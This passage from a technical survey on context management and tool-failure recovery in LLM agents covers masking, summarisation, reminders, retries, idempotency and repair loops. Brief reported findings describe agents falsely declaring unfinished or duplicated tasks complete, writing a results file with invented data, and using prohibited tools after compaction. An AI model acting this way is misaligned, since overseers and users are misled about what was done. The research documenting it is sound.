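*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With masking, the harness replaced all but the latest ten outputs with a placeholder and kept all the agent's reasoning and commands. With summaries, a model condensed 21 turns at a time, and the latest ten turns stayed word for word. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

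| Model | No management | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

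Masking and summaries each cut costs by roughly half in four of the five set-ups, and summaries were never clearly better than masking. Most differences in solve rate were within the margin of error. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, whose solve rate fell four points with masking and nine with summaries, both statistically significant drops.

Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. On a subset of 50 issues, they combined the methods by masking from the start and summarising only after many more turns. The combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

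The right number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. Ten worked well in SWE-agent, the main harness in the study, but performance fell sharply in another harness, OpenHands, until the researchers kept more. They think the reason is that OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the log, so ten turns contain less useful information. (Whether failed calls should stay in the history is a separate question.)

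### How cache prices change the result

Yang and colleagues tested the recommended form of masking again on 201 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted cached tokens separately. Once the agent has more than ten outputs, this "rolling" masking changes an old part of the prompt on every turn and so breaks the cache every time. They compared it with four alternatives:

- Batched masking waits until 20 outputs have accumulated, then masks the oldest ten together.
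- Break-even masking applies the inequality above and masks only when it predicts a saving.
- Summarisation works much as it did in the earlier study.
- Reflection uses extra model calls to shorten earlier parts of the history.

Each cell gives the change in cost compared with leaving the context alone, first with cached tokens billed at a tenth of the full price and then with them billed at full price.

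| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116% / −19% | +87% / −25% | +76% / −24% |
| Batched masking | +5% / −22% | +12% / −4% | −14% / −33% |
| Break-even masking | +3% / −26% | +2% / −21% | +7% / −21% |
| Summarisation | +22% / −14% | +28% / +3% | −19% / −53% |
| Reflection | +36% / +4% | +31% / +7% | +29% / +2% |

For the first two models, rolling masking started to save money only when a cached token cost about half as much as an uncached one, far above current prices. Summarisation was cheapest for Qwen3.8-27B, but the model solved 7.8 percentage points fewer tasks with it. Over a long run, the savings from a deletion can cover its cost. GLM-4.7-Flash, which averaged 171 steps, cost about 13% less with break-even masking when cached tokens were a tenth the price of uncached ones. Still, none of the study's 33 combinations of method,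 model and harness was cheaper than leaving the context unchanged across the whole range of current prices.

Agents also behave differently when information is missing. With rolling masking, Qwen3.6-27B fetched masked content again about twice per run and took five more steps on average. Cutting long outputs as they arrived left the cache intact, but agents ran an average of 60 commands instead of 52, and the cost rose by 4%. OpenDev treats long outputs similarly, but saves the full text where the agent can find it. All these runs used open models, with thinking disabled where possible, so frontier models may behave differently.

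Only 12% of the output tokens were provably stale. Masking just those would have saved less than 5%, even assuming no cache discount and no change in the agent's actions. Most of what a harness masks by age may therefore still be correct. Lindenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a window of recent outputs can also keep a file's old contents after the agent has modified the file.

Masking a tool output may help the agent if the output has gone out of date. In the web-service example, the agent had read "active (running)" before the disk filled up. If the harness had masked that line, the agent would have had to check again and would have learned that the service had stopped. A summary might instead keep the claim "the service is running" but omit the command and its position in the log, which would have shown how old the claim was. SWE-bench does not test this difference, because almost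 nothing in its tasks changes except through the agent's own commands.

### Rules that summaries leave out

Summaries can also lose instructions, which are supposed to remain fixed. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in OpenCode, another open-source coding agent. They compared five ways of shortening the context during long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

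None of the methods beat the default, in which the agent's own model writes a summary and continues from it in an otherwise fresh context. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, summarising earlier or later made little difference to the scores. The choice of method mattered more for some models than others. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 59% to 43%, but did not lower Opus 4.6's.

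Salle and colleagues also tested OpenDev's safeguard of saving the full history to a file and giving the file's location in the summary. Bui considers this "effectively non-lossy" because the agent can look up any detail, but the agent must first realise that something is missing. The safeguard brought no clear improvement in the tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 38% to about 24%. This part of the study covered only three papers, with two runs each.

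The scores held up fairly well because the agents' work was on disk. After its context is summarized, an agent can reread its code, but not a rule that appeared only in the user's first message. The program-rebuilding tasks had three such rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, and about two were missing by the tenth. In real conversations between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

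Salle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites another study in which agents used prohibited tools more often after compaction. Summarising can also change what a model states about its own situation, as one of the later security tests shows.

Some developers let the model decide when to summarise. The coding agent Cline gives its model a tool for requesting a summary, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to choose when to summarise and what to preserve. Better timing alone would not prevent a rule from being lost in a summary. A more direct solution is to keep the original instructions outside the summarised text, as Lindenbauer and colleagues did with the task prompt.

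Errors can also accumulate when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, as Bui found with OpenDev. For the separate step in which a model plans without tools, OpenDev now writes a fresh summary from the full history every five messages and adds the six most recent exchanges word for word. An earlier version that used only summaries lost file paths and variable names, and the agent then referred to files that did not exist.

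### Reminders near the end of the context

An instruction can lose its influence even while it remains in the context. In Bui's example, the standing instructions tell an agent to run the tests after every edit. It does so at first but stops after about 20 tool calls. Bui saw such failures consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. After 30 or more, agents reliably declared unfinished work complete, kept reading files without acting, or gave up after an error.

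When OpenDev detects one of eight situations, such as five or more reads in a row or an attempt to finish with items still on the to-do list, it adds a short reminder at the end of the context, just before the model chooses its next action. Each reminder addresses the specific problem. A reminder about unfinished items appears at most twice, and one about an error at most three times. Before Bui added these limits, some reminders appeared every turn and the agent got stuck responding to them.

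The reminders are user messages because Bui found that models followed these more often than additional system messages. Bui gives no figures for this or for the overall effect of reminders. The approach is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that restating the current value just before the question greatly improved the accuracy of most small models they tested. Reminders are also compatible with caching, since they add text at the end and leave earlier text unchanged. But a reminder that an item is unfinished can become outdated as soon as the agent finishes that item.

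### Loading the live state before each answer

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Conditioning*, explicitly separate an agent's static context from live state, such as a user's inventory and recent messages. They work at Tencent on an agent that coaches players of a competitive game. They focus mainly on *direction drift*, an answer that is complete and on topic but wrong for this player at this moment. For example, when a player asks which of their pets would beat an opponent's, the agent may recommend one for a skill the player has not unlocked.

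They blame this on asking one model to interpret the live state and write the reply at the same time. Their system moves many of the decisions that depend on live state into ordinary code:

1. As soon as the model has identified the type of question, the code looks it up in a table of about 50 types and starts the matching tool calls. Current data can then arrive before the system writes its reply.
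2. A separate model call lists what the request requires, and the code compares this list with what the player has. If a required item is missing, the reply must explain the problem and may not claim that the requirement is met.
3. The code keeps a record of advice from the previous 20 turns and prevents the agent from giving the same recommendation twice in a row.

Human annotators judged about 1,000 replies from 200 sessions against the state of the game at the time. The last three rows add the parts one at a time.

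| System | Correct replies | Sessions with every reply correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no tools | 61.1% | 20.0% |
| Planning agent with tools | 69.8% | 26.5% |
| With part 1 | 89.1% | 46.5% |
| With parts 1 and 2 | 89.9% | 56.5% |
| With all three parts | 96.7% | 83.5% |

The full system also began its reply after 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 for the planning agent. The gains are large, but they probably come partly from tuning. Developers had refined the full system while real players were using it, and Liu, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the planning agent was not refined to the same extent. All the evidence comes from one product.

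The system avoids many stale answers because it looks up the player's situation again for each question. But if the data does not load in time, the system has little else to use. The rules can also become outdated when the game changes, and maintaining them takes roughly one engineer-week per month. This approach suits a product with a known set of questions and a structured inventory. A coding agent in an unfamiliar project would have far less to put in such a table.

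### Turning lessons into standing instructions

In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) turn live output into static context. They had found that agents often ignored the solution in an error message. In one set of 70 cases, an agent called a tool named "final_answer", received an error listing the correct name, "final_answer_tool", and still did not correct itself in later steps.

After an error or a completed subtask, SCOPE has a model write two candidate lessons and choose the better one. A classifier then decides whether the lesson applies only to the current task or to future tasks as well. A lesson needs a confidence score of at least 0.85 to become permanent. SCOPE adds the lesson to the agent's standing instructions during the task, so it can affect the next step. When a category has more than ten permanent lessons, SCOPE merges similar ones, resolves contradictions and removes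 any that a more general lesson covers.

On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require tools, SCOPE raised the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 33% to 57%. Every method had two attempts per task. SCOPE used one attempt for instructions evolved to favor efficiency and the other for instructions evolved to favor thoroughness, which accounted for about 11 points of the 24-point gain. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 50% to 67%. In a simpler coding agent with GPT-5-mini, SCOPE raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 62%, while extra reflection without saving lessons added less than one point.

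Pei and colleagues also tested where to put the lessons. Agents solved 46% of the GAIA tasks with the lessons in the system prompt and 41% with them in the user prompt, although the user-prompt version produced fewer errors (1,000 against 1,461). The researchers think agents followed the user-prompt lessons too literally and stopped too early. This result is compatible with Bui's preference for user messages, because strict compliance helps when the reminder is to run the tests but can do harm when the lesson is only a rule of thumb.

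Adding a lesson to the system prompt during a task changes text near the front of the prompt, so the provider has to reprocess everything after it. Pei and colleagues did not measure the cost of this reprocessing. On a sample of 100 questions, SCOPE increased input tokens by 152%, but they did not separate cached from uncached tokens, so the price could increase by more than that.

A permanent lesson can also become outdated. The confidence score reflects how useful and actionable a lesson seems when SCOPE writes it, and the merging step compares lessons only with one another. SCOPE does not set expiry dates or check old lessons against the environment. Errors would still reveal some outdated lessons. For example, if a developer renamed "final_answer_tool", an agent following the old lesson would get an error, and SCOPE could write a new lesson.

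Other lessons could prevent the agent from finding out that they are wrong. When a website refused access, the efficiency version of SCOPE learned to hand the task to another agent immediately instead of retrying. If the agent stored a permanent lesson that a site was blocked, it would stop visiting the site and never see that the block had been lifted.

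## The next action after a failed tool call

SCOPE's lesson about blocked websites, to hand the task over at once, saves time if the site will never let the agent in, but it is a mistake if the site is only busy. After a failed tool call, an agent has to repeat the call, change it or stop, and the right choice depends on why the call failed. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by the response they require:

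| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A server replies that it is unavailable (HTTP 503) | Repeat the same call |
| Correctable | An edit fails because the text to replace is empty | Change the argument and call again |
| Permanent | A data service refuses access without a token (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |

Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. Similar errors can also need different responses. A retry can fix a rate limit that clears after a pause but not one that reflects a suspended account, a distinction Gupta (2025) makes in *ReliabilityBench*.

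### A timeout leaves the outcome unknown

After a timeout, the agent knows only that no reply arrived in time. If it was trying to charge a customer, there are three possibilities:

| What happened to the request | What an immediate check shows | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | No charge | Send it again |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | A charge | Leave it alone |
| It is still on its way | No charge yet | Wait, or resend it in a form that cannot run twice |

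In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. Li instructed the models to perform each action exactly once and recorded every action that took effect. The six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked whether an action had taken effect before resending the request. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still in transit, because the check found nothing and they sent a second request.

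More checking cannot solve this problem. An agent that never resends will fail whenever the original request was lost, and one that resends after a fixed time will create a duplicate whenever the original takes longer than that to arrive. Li proves that every strategy based only on checks has one of these weaknesses unless the service has a known maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

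The established remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, so the agent can safely resend it with the same key. When Li made every service accept keys, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 resends that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents whose first attempt had no key.

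Many software libraries retry failed requests by default. When Li's harness did this, the share of runs with no missing or duplicated actions fell from 72% to 50%. The harness repeated the action before the model saw an error. Users would rarely have found out about the duplicates, since agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained one.

Frontier models duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with about 30% of those they could check but that accepted no key. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator. A reply of "no charge" is accurate live output, but a request sent earlier may still arrive and create the charge.

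### How a recorded failure can encourage a repeat

The harness normally adds a failed call and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the same mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The record of the failure made all six more likely to write the same call again.

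Gumaan measures this with the *corrective gain*:

G = log P(call | before) − log P(call | after)

Here P is the probability that the model's next action is the failed call, word for word. "Before" is the context just before the attempt, and "after" is the same context with the failed call and its error message added. If the probability falls from 4% to 1%, G is ln 4, or about +1.39, and the added record has made a repeat less likely. If it rises from 1% to 4%, G is about −1.39.

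Gumaan gave every model the same failures by breaking correct calls in set ways, such as dropping an argument or misspelling the tool's name. In a simulated office with 12 tools, G averaged −17.4, which means the text of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely per token. The per-token effect was about the same in a second test, in which the models repaired short Python programs and read Python's own error output.

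Even a large increase in probability can leave a call very unlikely, so Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The smallest model reached 0.88 and Llama-3.2-1B only 0.25. If the models had always chosen the most likely token, they would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the attempt.

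The record contains the text of the call and a message that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that only acknowledged the call:

effect of the call's text = log P(call | after, neutral message) − log P(call | before)

effect of the failure message = log P(call | after, error message) − log P(call | after, neutral message)

The two add up to −G. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text contributed 9.9 and the failure message 4.0, for a total of 13.9. Across the six models, the text accounted for 83% of the effect in the office tests. The error message slightly encouraged repeats in these tests, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the argument again. In the Python test, error messages slightly discouraged repeats in two of the three models, but the effect of the text was many times larger.

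Neither a longer error that named the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls clearly changed the probability. Replacing the call with a short description of the problem removed about three-quarters of the effect. A bare marker that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text of the call. This resembles the finding in CICM that a message about an old value harmed Qwen2.5-7B's performance more when it appeared close to the question.

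### Four remedies in a working agent

Gumaan then tested four remedies on an agent running Qwen2.5-0.5B. The agent attempted 24 tasks with up to six steps each and always chose the most likely token. The second column gives the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failed call.

| What the harness did | Exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the standard record | 31% | 29% | 42% |
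| Added an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the failed call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Blocked the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deleted the failure and retried | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failure gave the worst result because it restored the context that had produced the failed call. A model that always picks the most likely token will then write the same call again. With random sampling, which Gumaan did not test, the model could write a different call.

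Blocking the text reduced repeats most clearly, but it did not make the agent change its approach. In one run with the standard record, the agent made the same malformed file-save call five times in a row. With the block in place, it sent the call again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

Only the instruction raised the number of solved tasks, from 10 to 14 of 24, and Gumaan does not explain why. The instruction's effect on repeats was within the margin of error. Besides repeating itself, the model wrote ordinary prose instead of the required tool call in 18% of its actions, and rearranging the context would not fix that.

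### Where the error message appears

Woo and colleagues tested larger open models and found that most gave up too easily. In their first experiment, they gave eight models 60 invented scenarios each, with read-only tools such as flight lookup. The table shows how often each model chose the correct next action when the harness delivered the error in the usual way, as the tool's output.

| Model | Retried after a temporary error | Corrected a bad argument | Stopped after a permanent error |
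|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 23% | 100% |

Seven models always stopped when they should have, but they mostly failed to retry when they should have. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again after almost every error. A perfect score in one column may therefore reflect a habit more than a correct diagnosis of the error. The low scores for correcting bad arguments fit what Pei and colleagues saw with the misnamed "final_answer" tool.

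The researchers then added one sentence of guidance for each kind of error, for example that the failure was temporary and a retry should work. The sentence gives away the answer, so these tests measure whether a model follows advice. They compared three main ways to deliver it:

1. At the end of the tool's output, after the error.
2. In a note that replaces the failed call and its output. The note gives the tool's name, the arguments and the error, and usually follows directly after the user's request.
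3. In the same note, but in a new user message after the failed call and its output, which stay in the context.

In the first position, the sentence helped some models much more than others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from retrying 33% of temporary failures to retrying all of them, while Qwen3-8B went from none to 8%. With the second form, all eight models retried every temporary failure and corrected at least 98% of bad arguments. When the note left out the guidance, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after only 30% of permanent errors, compared with 100% when the guidance was included.

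In the second form, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after a permanent error, even in 60 attempts with an explicit order not to call any tool again. When the researchers kept the failed exchange and added a new user message after it, the model stopped 59 times out of 60. It also stopped 58 times when the context contained three of its own failed calls. Whether it stopped seems to have depended on the structure of the conversation rather than on the instruction.

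A second experiment therefore tested the third form on 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The third form beat the second by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones, almost entirely because of Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the usual delivery, 2% with the second form and 100% with the third. Without the two Llama models that had this problem with the second form, the two forms performed almost the same.

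Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions. With the third form, the two models they tested chose a correct action 56% and 58% of the time, about 34 percentage points more often than with the usual delivery. Qwen3.6-27B did better with the third form than with the second (58% against 46%), which suggests that the failed exchange contains useful information. This difference is uncertain because there were only six sessions.

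### Results on ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet

Woo and colleagues built the third form into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, and tested it on complete tasks from two existing benchmarks in which a tool fails partway through a task. The engine had to detect errors from their wording and select the guidance itself.

The first was ToolMaze, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Tools Fail*. Woo and colleagues used its simplest tasks, which offer no alternative to the failed tool. The note raised the pass rate after visible errors by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion:

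| Models | Failure | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters | Temporary | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| 7–8 billion parameters | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 32 and 70 billion parameters | Temporary | 45% | 55% |
| 32 and 70 billion parameters | Permanent | 51% | 62% |

The model could not complete the task after a permanent failure, so a pass means only that it stopped calling tools. The engine gave the right guidance for 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors, the wrong guidance for 4% and none for the rest. A harness that was given the exact type of each failure scored 17 to 19 points higher than the engine, even though it put its guidance in the tool's output, which is the weaker position. Knowing the type of failure may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears.

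The second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, comes from Kraishan (2026), *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, and has 24 tasks in which a tool times out, disappears, changes the name of a parameter or silently returns a wrong value. The note had no measurable effect on the three visible failures. The score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Woo and colleagues used the silent failures only as a control, so they cannot explain this result.

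A more likely reason is that there was little room for improvement. Loud/Quiet scores the final state of the simulated environment. In Kraishan's own tests, two runs of the same task without any failure ended in the same state only 63% of the time. After a timeout or a renamed parameter, the rate was still 59–60%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 40%, and the engine gave no guidance for missing tools.

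Woo and colleagues also ran a small test with a coding agent, using two models on six tasks. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs with the note. Without the note, it reported the refusal in at most seven of 12 runs, and in five it wrote a results file with invented data.

### Too many repeats and too few retries

Gumaan's small models repeated failed calls that they should have changed, whereas most of Woo and colleagues' larger models gave up on calls that they should have retried. Corrective gain connects the two results. Woo and colleagues measured an average of about +0.5 per token in their own models, compared with about −1 in Gumaan's tests. Recording a failure usually made these larger models less likely to repeat the call, which is unhelpful when the failure is temporary. In about 12% of cases, it made them more likely to repeat it.

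Model size may explain the difference. In the model families Gumaan tested, the larger models copied less. A line fitted to all six models would reach zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, although Gumaan warned against relying on it. Woo and colleagues' results suggest that the change happens in smaller models, but their study used different tasks and errors.

This evidence bears on the common advice to keep failed actions in the context. Woo and colleagues attribute the advice to Yichao Ji, who argued from experience with the agent Manus that models stop repeating a mistake when it stays in their context. Ji also pointed out that leaving the history unchanged preserves the prompt cache.

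For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the evidence mostly supports keeping the failed call. Removing it made little difference for most models, but without it Llama-3.3-70B kept calling tools after permanent errors, and removal may also have hurt performance in real coding sessions. Keeping the error is not enough, though, because most models still failed to retry or correct their calls until a later message gave them guidance. For models below 2 billion parameters, Gumaan's results favor replacing the call with a short description. Neither study found that deleting the failure without a trace helped. Even Woo and colleagues' second form repeated the tool's name, its arguments and the error in the note.

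Advice to retry should also be limited to actions that are safe to repeat. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their controlled experiments and acknowledge that their engine cannot detect whether an action is safe to repeat. If it classified a timed-out payment as a harmless temporary failure, its note would encourage a retry, which could create the kind of duplicate that Li found.

### Frontier models after visible errors

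Unlike Gumaan or Woo and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues tested frontier models. They used 400 ToolMaze tasks, many of which have alternative tools. When no tools failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. The table shows their success rates when a tool failed, first with a standard prompt and then with a prompt that warned about tool failures and outlined how to recover.

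| Failure | Sonnet 4.6, standard | Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the warning, Sonnet 4.6 recovered almost fully from temporary errors, so it was able to retry but often didn't unprompted. Deciding whether to retry is hard partly because ToolMaze can return the same kind of error, such as HTTP 404 (not found), for both temporary and permanent failures. An agent may have to retry once to tell which it is.

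The tendency not to retry that Woo and colleagues found in open models seems largely absent in newer frontier models. In Li's tests, six frontier models completed 98–100% of tasks in which a timeout or server error had stopped a request from running, so that they had to send it again. They also caused very few duplicates in these runs. The comparison is loose because Li's tasks differed from ToolMaze's and offered no alternative tools.

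Exact repeats also seem to be rare in models larger than Gumaan's. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, half of them in versions that reason before they act. After a failure, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12–22% of runs, but with identical arguments in fewer than 2%. However, each failure in these tests occurred only once and the next call worked normally, so agents had little reason to get stuck.

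### Failures without an error message

Agents have much more trouble with silent failures, in which a tool returns output in the right format but with the wrong content. For example, the tool may return an old value from a cache, so the live output is itself stale.

To create silent failures, Kraishan's test software altered correct results, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of these runs, compared with 91.3% of runs with a visible error. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion. Detection rates for the three kinds of visible error were within one percentage point of one another, although the errors required different responses. Agents apparently reacted more to the presence of an error message than to the content of the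 result.

Models with reasoning noticed failures 9 percentage points less often than the same models without reasoning, but changed their next action 10 points more often. Both versions recovered about equally often. A language model judged whether agents had noticed a failure by reading what they wrote afterward, so it would have missed cases where a reasoning model noticed a failure but didn't mention it.

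A wrong value also does not always affect what an agent does. After silent failures, Kraishan's agents left the environment in the expected state about as often as after timeouts. But they sometimes passed the wrong value on to the user, which the benchmark's recovery measure does not count.

In ToolMaze, silent failures cut the success rates of Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to below 10% with the standard prompt. The warning raised Gemini's success rate on temporary silent failures to 43%, so the model could have detected many of the errors it had missed. Kraishan's simpler instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected had no effect on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues' warning was more specific about what could go wrong and what to do next, which may explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed.

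Larger models may be only slightly better at recovering from failures. Among the six open models in Zhu and colleagues' study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on tasks without failures but only 5 points in recovery.

Software around the tool can make some silent failures visible. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor checked results and, when one broke a rule, attached a notice and a list of tools that could help. This raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Such a monitor can catch a negative stock count but not a plausible wrong number. In one of Li's tests, the network delivered a request twice and the agent received a normal confirmation. Frontier models caused duplicates in 74% of these runs, and checking afterwards could have revealed the duplicates but not prevented them.

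## Repairing code and terminal work over several rounds

The output of a failing software test is one of the more useful error messages an agent can get. It often includes the input, the correct result and the program's actual result, and the agent can usually rerun the test without side effects such as a duplicate charge. Coding agents use such tests in a repair loop. The model writes a program, the harness runs the tests, and the model reads the output and revises the program, until the tests pass or the attempts run out.

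In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) describe how OpenAI's o4-mini corrected a program in two revisions. The program had to calculate the minimum cost of making all the numbers in a list equal. The first version returned 122 instead of 118 for one list, probably because it tried too few target values. The model added more, and the second version passed that test but failed another. The model widened the search again, and the third version passed every test. On a different problem, DeepSeek-R1 received feedback ten times in a row that its program was too slow, but none of its revisions solved the problem.

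### The same budget spent on fresh attempts

A repair loop can beat a single try just because it gets more tries. A fair comparison is with the same number of fresh attempts, each made without seeing the earlier failures. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of five fresh attempts solves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A repair loop with five tries therefore has to beat 83%.

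In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each failed one once, its pass rate on programming problems from the APPS dataset was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two drafts and made up to ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Varied drafts helped more than repeated repairs, perhaps because they made it likely that at least one draft was close to a correct program.

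Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at explaining what was wrong with their own code. When people explained the errors instead of GPT-4, the share of its repaired programs that passed rose from 33% to 53%. GPT-3.5 also did better with GPT-4's explanations than with its own, and repairing code with them beat starting over at every budget.

### What each round adds

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let seven newer models repair their code up to four times on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end of each round.

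| Model | First attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
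| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% |

The first repair gave the largest gain for all seven models, both here and on MBPP, a second set of 257 problems. Later gains were smaller partly because each round left fewer problems to solve, but the success rate on the remaining problems also fell. Together, the seven models failed 229 times on their first attempt. The first repair fixed 78 of these failures (34%), the second fixed 21 of the remaining 151 (14%), the third 16 of 130 (12%) and the fourth 4 of 114 (4%). The problems left at the end were presumably the hardest.

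Some of the first-round gain may come from fixing the format of replies rather than debugging the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a low score partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracts code from a reply.

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues tested four existing tools and a simple baseline, each with three models, and allowed up to ten repairs (*Is Three the Magic Number?*, 2026). The tasks included writing code, writing tests and translating programs. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs. From the sixth repair on, no single repair raised the average number of completed tasks by more than 2%.

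The size of the first gain depended heavily on what information the opening prompt contained. The tool OpenCodeInterpreter normally includes the tests in that prompt, and the first repair then raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6%. In a version without the tests, the first repair raised it by 871%, probably because it mostly supplied test requirements missing from the prompt.

Zhang and Kothari gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 LeetCode problems that the models had often failed before. The two models that reason before answering kept improving over many rounds, while the other two often levelled off after one or two.

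Success at repair also depends on the type of error. The models Arimbur tested eventually repaired about 77% of the HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined name shows where the fault is, while a wrong answer may mean that the whole approach is wrong. On Zhang and Kothari's harder problems, a revision passed more tests than its predecessor about 35% of the time after a wrong answer and 20% of the time after a program ran too slowly.

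Kiecker and colleagues and Zhang and Kothari did not compare repair with fresh attempts. Arimbur did so for four models, with five tries each:

| Model | Repair | Fresh attempts | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
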